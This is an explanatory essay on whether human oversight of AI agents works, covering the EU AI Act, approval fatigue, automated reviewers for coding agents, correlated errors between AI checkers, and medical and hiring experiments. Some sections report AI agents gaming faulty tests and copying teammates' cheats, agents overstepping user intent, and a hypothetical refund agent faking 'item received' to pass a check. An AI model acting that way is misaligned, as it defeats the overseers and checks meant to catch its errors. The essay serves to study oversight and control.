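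### The burden on users

The Act leaves providers of systems outside the high-risk category largely free to decide how far to design for oversight. Mitchell and colleagues trace the burden on users partly to product design. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell people to audit outputs and check for mistakes, but users have almost no tools for doing so. They have to pursue their own goal, approve actions, check accuracy and foresee side effects while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than they can read them.

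The criticism also applies to Article 14. Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. The recruiter may interpret the first ranking of the day well but have little capacity left to interpret the three-hundredth. Mitchell and colleagues also think that overseeing a task makes people worse at overseeing it, because people who stop doing a task lose the skill to judge it.

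Mitchell and colleagues describe how training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate systems on users' approval. If a tired reviewer approves a plan because it reads smoothly, the developer counts the approval as a success, and the next version learns to write smoother plans, even if nobody intends this. The paper presents this loop as a possibility, citing research on flattery by chatbots rather than measurements from agents in use.

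Their proposals for developers mostly slow the user down at chosen moments. The software could ask the recruiter to record her own view of an applicant before it shows the agent's ranking, so the ranking doesn't anchor her. At a high-stakes step, it could ask her what assumption her approval rests on. It could show related actions together as one set of changes. Automatic checks could handle matters that need no judgement, such as whether an applicant for a forklift job has the right licence.

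Deployers would schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. They would also choose reviewers who don't benefit from an approval, and drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. At the shop, recruiters might rank some applicants without AI each month, and someone other than the warehouse manager who needs staff by Friday would check the list.

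Mitchell and colleagues therefore only partly support the case for designing oversight into the product. They agree that better tools are necessary, but warn that explanations can be wrong or can increase unwarranted trust in a system, and that no interface fully eliminates fatigue in long sessions. Their position paper collects measures from earlier research and adds a few new ones, but doesn't test whether an agent with all of them causes less harm. It also isn't independent of *The Oversight Fallacy*, since Samir Passi is an author of both.

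Providers may also have a commercial reason not to build oversight into their products. Passi and Singh observe that companies sell agents on seamlessness, while oversight needs points of friction where a person can inspect or halt the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users like systems less when those systems reduce overreliance. If the shop's recruiters prefer an agent that doesn't make them stop and think, a provider that adds friction could lose the sale. Supporters of oversight by design can take this as a reason to make such features compulsory, but it is also a reason to doubt that providers will add them voluntarily.

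### What agent platforms offer

Current products offer basic controls. When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users that ChatGPT asks permission before taking consequential actions. Users can also interrupt it, take over its browser or stop a task. Passi and Singh quote the company's assurance that "you're always in control" and object that this makes the user responsible for preventing harm.

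OpenAI's developer toolkit leaves the approval rules, the reviewer's screen and the choice of reviewer to the company that builds on it. Mitchell and colleagues say that Anthropic's approach of permission settings and pre-approved plans relies on what the user provides at the start and on the agent to come back with questions. They also find that guidance from Salesforce and Amazon Web Services discusses the roles people should play but not how people behave when they supervise for long periods.

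Records of what an agent did vary more between products. HackerNoon reports that the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covered 30 leading agents, found detailed action traces with visible reasoning in only 10. Another six summarized the reasoning but gave no detailed record of the tools used. These figures may already be out of date, given how fast agents have changed.

A full record isn't always enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) studied how people verify an agent's work. This was difficult partly because the work had assumptions built into it, and partly because users' own idea of a correct answer could change. The recruiter might start by looking for warehouse experience and decide halfway down the list that reliability matters more. The recruiter couldn't then tell from a log of the agent's steps whether the ranking was right.

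### Testing whether oversight works

A provider can more easily show that a stop button works than that someone will press it when they should. Many proposed checks are about whether the button works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), for example, translates Article 14 into checks such as confirming that an operator can take control at any time. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions that would suit the shop's agent, including who is responsible for oversight and how much overseers need to know about AI. AESIA also offers a self-assessment checklist for human oversight.

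Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that a checklist can confirm that all the parts of oversight exist without showing that oversight reduces risk. An auditor can confirm that the recruiter has heard of automation bias, but there is no agreed way to measure whether she is aware of it when she makes a decision. They argue that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could always claim in hindsight that its own was the best possible.

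Langer and colleagues compare checklists with experiments. In an experiment, overseers would watch a system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and made accurate corrections. A provider could use experiments to compare two versions of a screen. But experiments need people trained in such research, and results from a hospital may not hold in a recruitment office. It is also unclear how often to repeat the experiments after software updates or changes of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest that a company start with a checklist and run an experiment if the answers aren't clear enough.

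Any such test needs a standard for passing. Gaube and colleagues describe three, from least to most demanding: a person takes over when the system fails, a person finds and corrects the system's errors, or the person and the system together do better than either would alone. The recruiter could meet the first standard by filling the jobs by hand on a day when the agent is down, and still miss every unfair ranking when it is running.

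AESIA's guideline describes a less demanding test, in which the provider builds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. The deployer uses it before launch and in training to see whether staff notice the errors. In one example, a system for granting social aid proposes an amount that doesn't match a family's income and needs. The official should spot this, mark it as an error and enter the right range.

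Small tests like this give only rough answers. Suppose the shop plants 20 bad rankings and the recruiter catches 14, or 70%. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 88%. If she caught 140 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 63% to 76%, but the shop would have to prepare ten times as many errors and the test would take her far longer.

The recruiter will probably also look harder than usual if she knows she is being tested. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output, and giving a reviewer who misses them a break or more training. AESIA would keep such errors out of live use, where one could lead to a real mistake. A provider might avoid that risk by having the software withdraw each planted error as soon as the recruiter has ruled on it.

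Ordinary usage data can help too. Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people disagree with the agent less as its work becomes more complex, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. None of these signs is conclusive, since an experienced recruiter may just be faster. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that this tracking is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes, and that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, a recruiter whose bonus depends on overrides can overrule good rankings to earn it.

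Who runs the test also matters. Under the Act, providers of some high-risk systems can assess their own compliance through internal control. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cautions that more documentation from a process the provider controls does not necessarily amount to independent verification. The shop could ask for planted-error results before signing a contract, but those would come from other people reviewing other applicants. Its own recruiters might do better or worse, so it would have to test them as well.

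## The case against relying on human overseers

Testing recruiters is worthwhile only if they have a fair chance of passing. Some critics think people in general review machines too poorly for either the deployer's procedures or the provider's design to depend on human review. Among these critics, scholars of law and public policy want institutions to prove that oversight works before relying on it. Security executives and AI companies instead want software to do the routine supervision and people to set the rules and handle exceptions.

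### Green's argument about government algorithms

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies and sorted them by what they require of people. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions. Others stress human discretion, for instance by reminding officials that they may overrule the algorithm. The rest require "meaningful" human input, which means the official should understand the system and have real power to depart from it.

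Green argues that an agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who does very little, such as a tax clerk who clicks on every refund. Letting officials overrule the algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases, and the research Green cites suggests that they often follow its bad advice and reject its good advice. Requiring meaningful human input is stricter, but Green doubts that explanations or training make people much better at spotting wrong outputs. Agencies also tend to adopt an algorithm because it does a task better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

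Newer rules such as Vought's memorandum and Article 14 partly close the first gap, since an organisation can't avoid them by adding a token reviewer, but they don't change what human overseers are able to do.

Green also thinks weak oversight does harm by making a faulty system easier to defend. An agency can promote an algorithm as better than its staff, then answer complaints about errors by saying staff check everything. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score whose maker kept its workings secret, partly because the judges were free to disregard it. Police in Detroit defended facial recognition by pointing to the people who check its matches. In such cases the human check takes the place of evidence that the algorithm is good enough, and the agency and its vendor can more easily avoid blame.

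Under Green's remedy, the tax office would first have to justify using the refund agent at all and show evidence that the oversight it proposes works. If it had none, it could run experiments in which clerks and the agent handled refunds together. The public would then review the case, and the office could switch the agent on only after democratic approval. This is much stricter than Vought's procedure, in which the official who wants the system may sign off despite an independent reviewer's objections.

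Gathering proof takes time, and delay can hurt people too. If clerks get 1% of refunds wrong and the agent gets 0.5% wrong, every month of trials leaves taxpayers with twice as many errors as they would have had with the agent. But this assumes the office already knows the agent's error rate, and that the agent's mistakes don't fall mainly on the people least able to complain. Green wants the office to establish such things first.

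### Institutions that expect overseers to fail

The legal scholar Johann Laux supports Green's demand for evidence but warns that a report presented as proof of fairness may give false certainty. Although a trial can count wrong payments, people disagree about what makes a decision fair.

Laux borrows from democratic theory and proposes treating AI overseers with "institutionalised distrust". Democracies hold elections and keep independent courts because officials may be incompetent or corrupt, and these safeguards give citizens a reason to trust those officials. The same distrust would apply both to the clerk who can change a refund before the tax office pays it and to the auditor who reads the logs a month later.

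He derives six principles. First, the tax office would justify its oversight and test whether its overseers are competent. Second, it would rotate outside auditors, so that they aren't lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again. Third, groups would make some decisions, so that one person's bad motives matter less. Fourth, no oversight body would have unlimited power, and several might compete. Fifth, taxpayers could appeal, and negligent overseers might be liable. Sixth, the office would publish how well its oversight works, whether a person really took part, and whether that person relied on AI.

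The principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years has less time to learn the system. Groups can amplify their members' errors as well as cancel them out. The EU AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from certain remote biometric identification systems. Laux argues that two are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgement, and would add a third if the aim is better judgement.

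Laux expects the six principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. That is a serious limit if Green is right, since Green's main complaint is about competence. Three clerks who each have 14 seconds and no order history will probably miss the same wrong refunds. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act on related grounds. The Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, and the paper argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Making the clerks aware of the bias, for example, would not give them more time to check refunds.

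### Handing routine supervision to software

The technical argument is that AI agents take too many actions, too quickly, for people to keep up. *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try* (Witts, 2026) reports on a security conference where Francis deSousa of Google Cloud warned that a breach can now take as little as thirty seconds and concluded that AI must be used to fight AI. Dave Aitel of OpenAI predicted that within a year people would stop reviewing individual code changes.

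Many who argue against relying on human overseers sell the alternative. Google Cloud and OpenAI sell AI systems. Nancy Wang, technology chief of the password and access company 1Password, recommends short-lived access rights and automatic enforcement of rules, with experts investigating only meaningful changes, in Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* (2026). Anna Collard of KnowBe4, a security company, tells IT-Online that reliance on human approval is already reaching breaking point.

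Some customers agree, and their view is better evidence. Witts quotes PayPal's security chief, Shaun Khalfan, who takes people out of the response when the company is certain that a threat is real. Emma Smith, who holds the same post at Vodafone, said that companies rely least on controls that depend on human behaviour. However, much of the talk about speed concerned defence against attackers, and less urgent tasks, such as refunding a shopper, can wait an hour.

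*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI applies the idea to Codex, its agent for programmers. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files and run commands but can't freely use the network. If it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate AI agent approves or refuses the request and gives a reason. After a refusal, Codex has to find a safer way or ask the user.

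In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, so the limits on access meant that 93% of the actions needed no one's judgement. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer way in 4 of the refused cases, and a person had to deal with the other 3. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the sandbox keeps the same limits and only the reviewer changes.

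Anthropic went further in August 2026 and made a similar automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the check blocked 89% of dangerous commands in a study where human testers caught 13.6%. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Anthropic's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives less favorable figures. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped what its user wanted, though with so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The article calls switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who already approves every action carefully.

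If a checker for the shop's refunds performed as well as that, it would flag about 8 of the 10 wrong refunds each day, along with 8 good ones. A clerk could spend half an hour on each of the 16, compared with 14.4 seconds if every refund needed approval. About two wrong refunds a day would still go through. Checking refunds differs from checking code, so the real rates might be quite different, but the example shows why the idea appeals to people who have given up on approving everything.

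### Who decides what the check looks for

Someone has to define what the checker should treat as a problem. Anthropic writes fixed instructions for interpreting an action and judging whether the user authorised it. Customers can change what the checker treats as trusted, what it blocks and what exceptions it allows. Anthropic supplies more than twenty blocking rules as a starting point.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. That judgement falls under the fixed part, so a customer who noticed the pattern could add blocking rules but couldn't change how the checker determines consent. Only the shop, however, knows that it never refunds opened software. Automating the review therefore leaves both the provider and the deployer with work to do. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large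 AI developers, likewise asks developers, deployers and users each to make deliberate choices about the limits of an agent's authority in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026).

A narrow instruction can also lead the checker to leave out problems it would otherwise report. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models (2026)* describes medical scenarios that contained a critical finding unrelated to the model's assigned task. GPT-5 left out the finding in every valid response when told to focus on the task. Claude Opus 4.8 reported it in 96% of cases, even under instructions that forbade mentioning it. If the shop tells its checker to look for refunds above the purchase price, it shouldn't assume that the checker will mention a bank account that belongs to someone else.

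The checker also needs something to compare the work with. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* points out that an AI reviewer that sees the code but no separate statement of what it should do can check the code only against itself. A refund checker that reads only the agent's summary has the same problem. It needs the returns policy and the warehouse's record of what came back.

### When two AI systems share a blind spot

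A second AI system adds most when it fails on different cases from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models that judge the same claims. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

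Suppose one model accepts 10% of bad refunds and the other accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, the correlation ρ is zero and both models accept the same 0.5%, or 5 of every 1,000 bad refunds. If the weaker model also accepts every bad refund that the better one does, the overlap is 5%, or 50 in 1,000. With a correlation of 0.26, it is about 22 in 1,000. Each model's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the shop couldn't find out which case it was in by measuring the models separately.

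Buying the checker from a different company may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five datasets, using simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy also mattered, so a more diverse pair could still perform worse. The models judged fixed claims rather than each other's work, where Gorbett and colleagues think errors may correlate more.

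Older models from three companies show a similar pattern in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

There are limits to what a checker can tell us about its own weaknesses. *What Lies Beyond Perception (2026)* proves, within a formal model, that a system can't discover from its own perceptions that it confuses two situations it has seen separately. It can learn this only from another system or person able to tell them apart.

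Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The shop asks both models whether a kettle came back, and separately whether it didn't. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one, and if both models do so, they share an error. In the paper's worked example, both models accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs. In 6 of these they also accept the true one, which exposes the mistake. The other 4 look the same as correct answers, so finding no contradictions doesn't show that the checker is reliable.

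People aren't automatically a better second opinion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker (2026)* notes that human teams working independently also make correlated mistakes. It argues that a person's independence from a machine has to be measured, and that badly organised review can easily destroy that independence. *Complementary Vulnerabilities (2026)* proposes measuring it in medicine by checking whether a clinician and a model fail on the same cases. A hospital can do this only for cases where it can establish the right answer, and it would have to repeat the check each time the model changes.

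### What remains for people

Supporters of automated supervision mostly want to keep some human oversight. A column in SC Media describes people monitoring agents, defining policies and handling exceptions. Babak Hodjat, AI chief at the IT services company Cognizant, explains in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions* that one agent there may watch another and decide that a transaction needs a person. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

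This moves human judgement to an earlier point. Whoever decides how suspicious a refund must look before the checker stops it affects thousands of shoppers without considering any of them individually. Someone whose case doesn't look unusual may never reach a person. That seems acceptable for kettles, provided the shopper can complain, but it is much harder to accept for a family's rent money, and Green's demand for public approval would apply to the threshold as much as to the agent. Green and the security executives both have a low opinion of human review, but if a trial failed, Green would keep the system switched off, whereas the executives would look for a better automatic check.

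Handling only exceptions also creates a training problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to oversee AI by practising work that the AI now does. In the TechTarget article, the analyst Fern Halper gives the example of call centres, where AI agents take over junior employees' routine work and pass on the complex cases. The employees then have to handle those cases without the experience they would have gained from routine ones.

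The shop could reduce this problem by having the clerk review 20 randomly chosen refunds a day that the checker didn't flag, along with the order history. This would keep the clerk familiar with ordinary cases and could reveal errors that both AI systems miss. If two wrong refunds a day were getting through, the clerk would find one about every 50 days. If a change in the returns policy caused both systems to make more mistakes and 40 a day got through, the clerk would find one every two or three days.

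## Do people who approve AI actions catch the errors?

A clerk who reads 20 refunds a day with the order history open has a fair chance of noticing a bad one. Reviewers who must approve or reject all 2,000 have a much harder job. If they still reliably caught errors, the approval step alone would nearly be enough for the shop.

Psychologists studied this problem long before language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) looked at industrial plants and aircraft where a person watches an automatic system and takes over when it fails. Designers leave the operator the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including most emergencies. These tasks need more skill than routine operation, but the operator's skill fades because the machine now does the routine work. People who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it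 was doing, but someone who has to take over from a machine in a hurry doesn't have time to do that.

Staying attentive is also hard. Drawing on earlier studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. At the shop, one refund in 200 is wrong, so a clerk who spends 30 seconds on each refund would come across an error about once every 100 minutes.

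Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing an automatic system because it decides better than the operator, and then asking the operator to judge its decisions. She wrote, "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." That is a little too strong for the shop, where a clerk who makes more mistakes than the agent overall may still spot some of the agent's, such as a 6,000-dollar refund for a kettle. Experiments can measure how many of these mistakes people spot.

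### When the advice is wrong

Medicine has some of the best experiments, because researchers can often establish the right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

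An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In another experiment that Sánchez covers, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader finds) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The group was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But the result matters wherever software flags suspicious refunds for a clerk, because the clerk may check the unflagged ones less carefully.

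Even people trained in AI can miss its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and they were free to consult a language model or ignore it. For half of them, the researchers planted serious errors in the model's advice on three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group that received sound advice, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. The course may still have helped, but the trial couldn't measure this because it had no untrained physicians for comparison.

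Explanations don't reliably help either, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. The paper also says that people defer to an AI system more as its output gets harder to check.

People can also miss errors in advice they believe comes from a human. Sánchez also reports an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. If a shop replaced its agent with a confident junior clerk, the supervisor might approve the clerk's mistakes as well.

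### Overruling good advice

Reviewers can also fail by rejecting what they should accept. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment that is directly relevant to the shop's recruitment agent. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

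About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade.

The warning and the explanation didn't protect the applicants, because people followed the generic system, which discriminated, as readily as the fair one. People who decided alone somewhat favoured women, while those who used the generic system discriminated against them. The fair system removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias.

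Yet even when the AI system graded one applicant two steps above the other, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by following the system every time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say it describes their results better than automation bias does. The advice influenced people enough that they passed on the system's discrimination, but they followed it too rarely to benefit from its accuracy. Green had found both failings in earlier research on government algorithms.

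The EU Policy Lab, the Commission team behind the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this conclusion for brief choices between strangers. It doesn't measure the share of errors people caught, because neither applicant in a pair was simply the wrong answer. Some participants also objected to the characteristics on offer and to how the system presented its advice. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for more guidance on when to override an AI system and said they got no feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, which is also true of recruiters who never hear what happened to the people they rejected.

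A trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, suggests that people can gain little from access to a model that outperforms them. Fifty physicians worked through difficult cases, and half the physicians had access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why physicians with access scored so far below the model alone. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions.

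### Whether skill fades

Bainbridge's claim about lost practice is harder to test because it requires following people for months. Researchers have tried in two studies of colonoscopy, with conflicting results.

Budzyń and colleagues, whose study Sánchez summarises, looked at 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They counted only examinations the doctors did without the software. In the three months before it arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, the figure was 22.4%. But the patients were different, and something else may have changed between the two periods.

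Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software, but the trial showed no lasting gain or loss afterwards.

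A modest loss of skill would fit both results. The Norwegian figures for experienced doctors, which are not adjusted for differences between patients, are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study, which did adjust for other factors, suggests a fall of between 11% and 47%. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps under 5 millimetres. An earlier trial found that this kind of software helps most with small growths, so doctors could have become worse at finding those without the Norwegian trial showing it.

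Skill loss is a plausible risk for the shop, but it would take time to appear because the present reviewers used to process refunds themselves. Bainbridge worried about the next generation of workers, who would have to check a machine's work without ever having done it.

### What people do with permission prompts

AI agents for programmers provide the most data on approval steps in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off. Gomes and McPeak similarly write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people who use the coding tool Cursor stop reading carefully after enough prompts. Both companies offer automatic review as the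 alternative, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that anyone was inattentive. If nearly everything an agent proposes is fine, a careful reviewer will approve nearly everything. Let *e* be the share of actions that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects by mistake. The approval rate is then:

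1 − *ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

At the shop, *e* is 0.005. Four very different reviewers would have almost the same approval rate over a day's 2,000 refunds:

| Reviewer | Wrong refunds rejected, out of 10 | Good refunds rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Catches 60% of errors | 6 | 0 | 99.7% |
| Rejects one refund in 200 at random | 0.05 on average | 9.95 on average | 99.5% |
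| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

A manager who saw only the approval rates couldn't tell the perfect reviewer from the random one.

Other usage figures are just as hard to interpret. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may read plans more carefully, or they may reject safe plans because they would rather do the job another way, which is a less likely reason to refuse a single command.

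Interruptions have the same problem. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic's February 2026 study, found that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt more. Claude sorted the reasons for interrupting, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations themselves. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which looks like oversight. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally.

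Measuring whether approvers pay attention requires knowing which actions were bad. For Anthropic's comparison of its automatic check with human testers, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline consistent with approval fatigue.

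Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Requiring the testers' approval as well would have added very little, because they stopped only six commands that the check let through, bringing the total to 943. But the testers were working in an environment built for the study, where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. Programmers may be more careful with their own code.

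### Reading every refund

Suppose the shop has people review all 2,000 refunds and gives them 30 seconds for each. That takes 16 hours and 40 minutes a day, which is a little more than two full-time reviewers can do. If they catch 60% of the ten wrong refunds, four still go through. If they did only as well as Anthropic's testers, eight or nine would go through.

At 30 dollars an hour, the review costs 500 dollars a day. The six wrong refunds that the reviewers stop would have cost 240 dollars. Even perfect reviewers would save only 400 dollars, so on an ordinary day the shop would lose less money by accepting the mistakes. On a day when the agent's error rate jumps to 2%, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors would stop 24 wrong refunds and save 960 dollars, more than the review costs. But the shop would have to pay them on ordinary days too, and after weeks of correct refunds they might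 no longer catch 60%.

### What a rejection does to the next case

Catching an error may not be a full success when several agents are involved, though it has counted as one so far. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents that tested whether cheating spreads among them. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code couldn't pass. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the test, or they could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

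Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions and whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read the code, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat, although nearly all the cheats in the record were labelled "rejected". Other agents could still read how a rejected cheat worked.

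Some of the 59 might have cheated anyway. In another experiment, 30 of 68 agents cheated with nothing to copy, because they were told in their instructions that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The clearest evidence that rejection matters comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only the label on a cheat. Agents copied the cheat much less often when it was labelled "rejected" than when it was labelled "accepted", though most still copied it.

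Some other measures worked better than a rejection. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat, with 82% of agents cheating despite a warning. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

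Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems in which honest code was bound to fail one test. Office agents may rarely face such tasks, but a shop could easily create a similar situation. For example, if several refund agents share a log, one might get past a broken warehouse check by typing "item received" for goods that never came back. A clerk who rejects that refund saves 40 dollars. To protect the other refunds, someone also has to repair the check and keep the trick out of the shared log.

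### What laboratory tasks leave out

Most of these experiments probably exaggerate some part of the problem. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than radiologists would see in practice, and no patient's treatment depended on their answers. People at work can also phone a colleague, look up a customer's history or learn over several months where a system tends to fail.

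Studies could also understate how often reviewers miss errors at work. Participants know they are being watched and work for only an hour or two, while a clerk may review refunds for months, with a growing queue and a manager who wants it cleared. When errors are as rare as one in 200, the clerk also has less reason to expect one than a radiologist who has just seen several bad suggestions.

Radiologists, who are easy to mislead in the laboratory, did better with AI in a real breast screening programme. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the usual reading by two radiologists. With AI support, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. They correctly cleared the same share of healthy women in both groups. The trial doesn't show how many of the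 AI system's mistakes the radiologists caught. If the system makes few enough mistakes, people using it can get good results even when they catch hardly any of them.

Anthropic also found that, among real Claude Code sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

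### Where approval helps

Sánchez suggests that people benefit from AI advice when they can check it easily. A radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked, but a physician who reads a fluent, well-argued diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning to check it. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results. It suggests that an approval step works best when the reviewer can see what the action will do and compare it with something other than the agent's own account.

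Expertise can help reviewers catch errors by allowing them to compare an AI system's statements with the evidence. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical AI system, contained clinically significant invented content. The cardiologists overseeing AMIE usually identified this content, and they made fewer errors overall with the system than without it. They could check its statements against the patient's test results and notice, for instance, when a response mentioned a feature of a heart scan that wasn't in the scan report.

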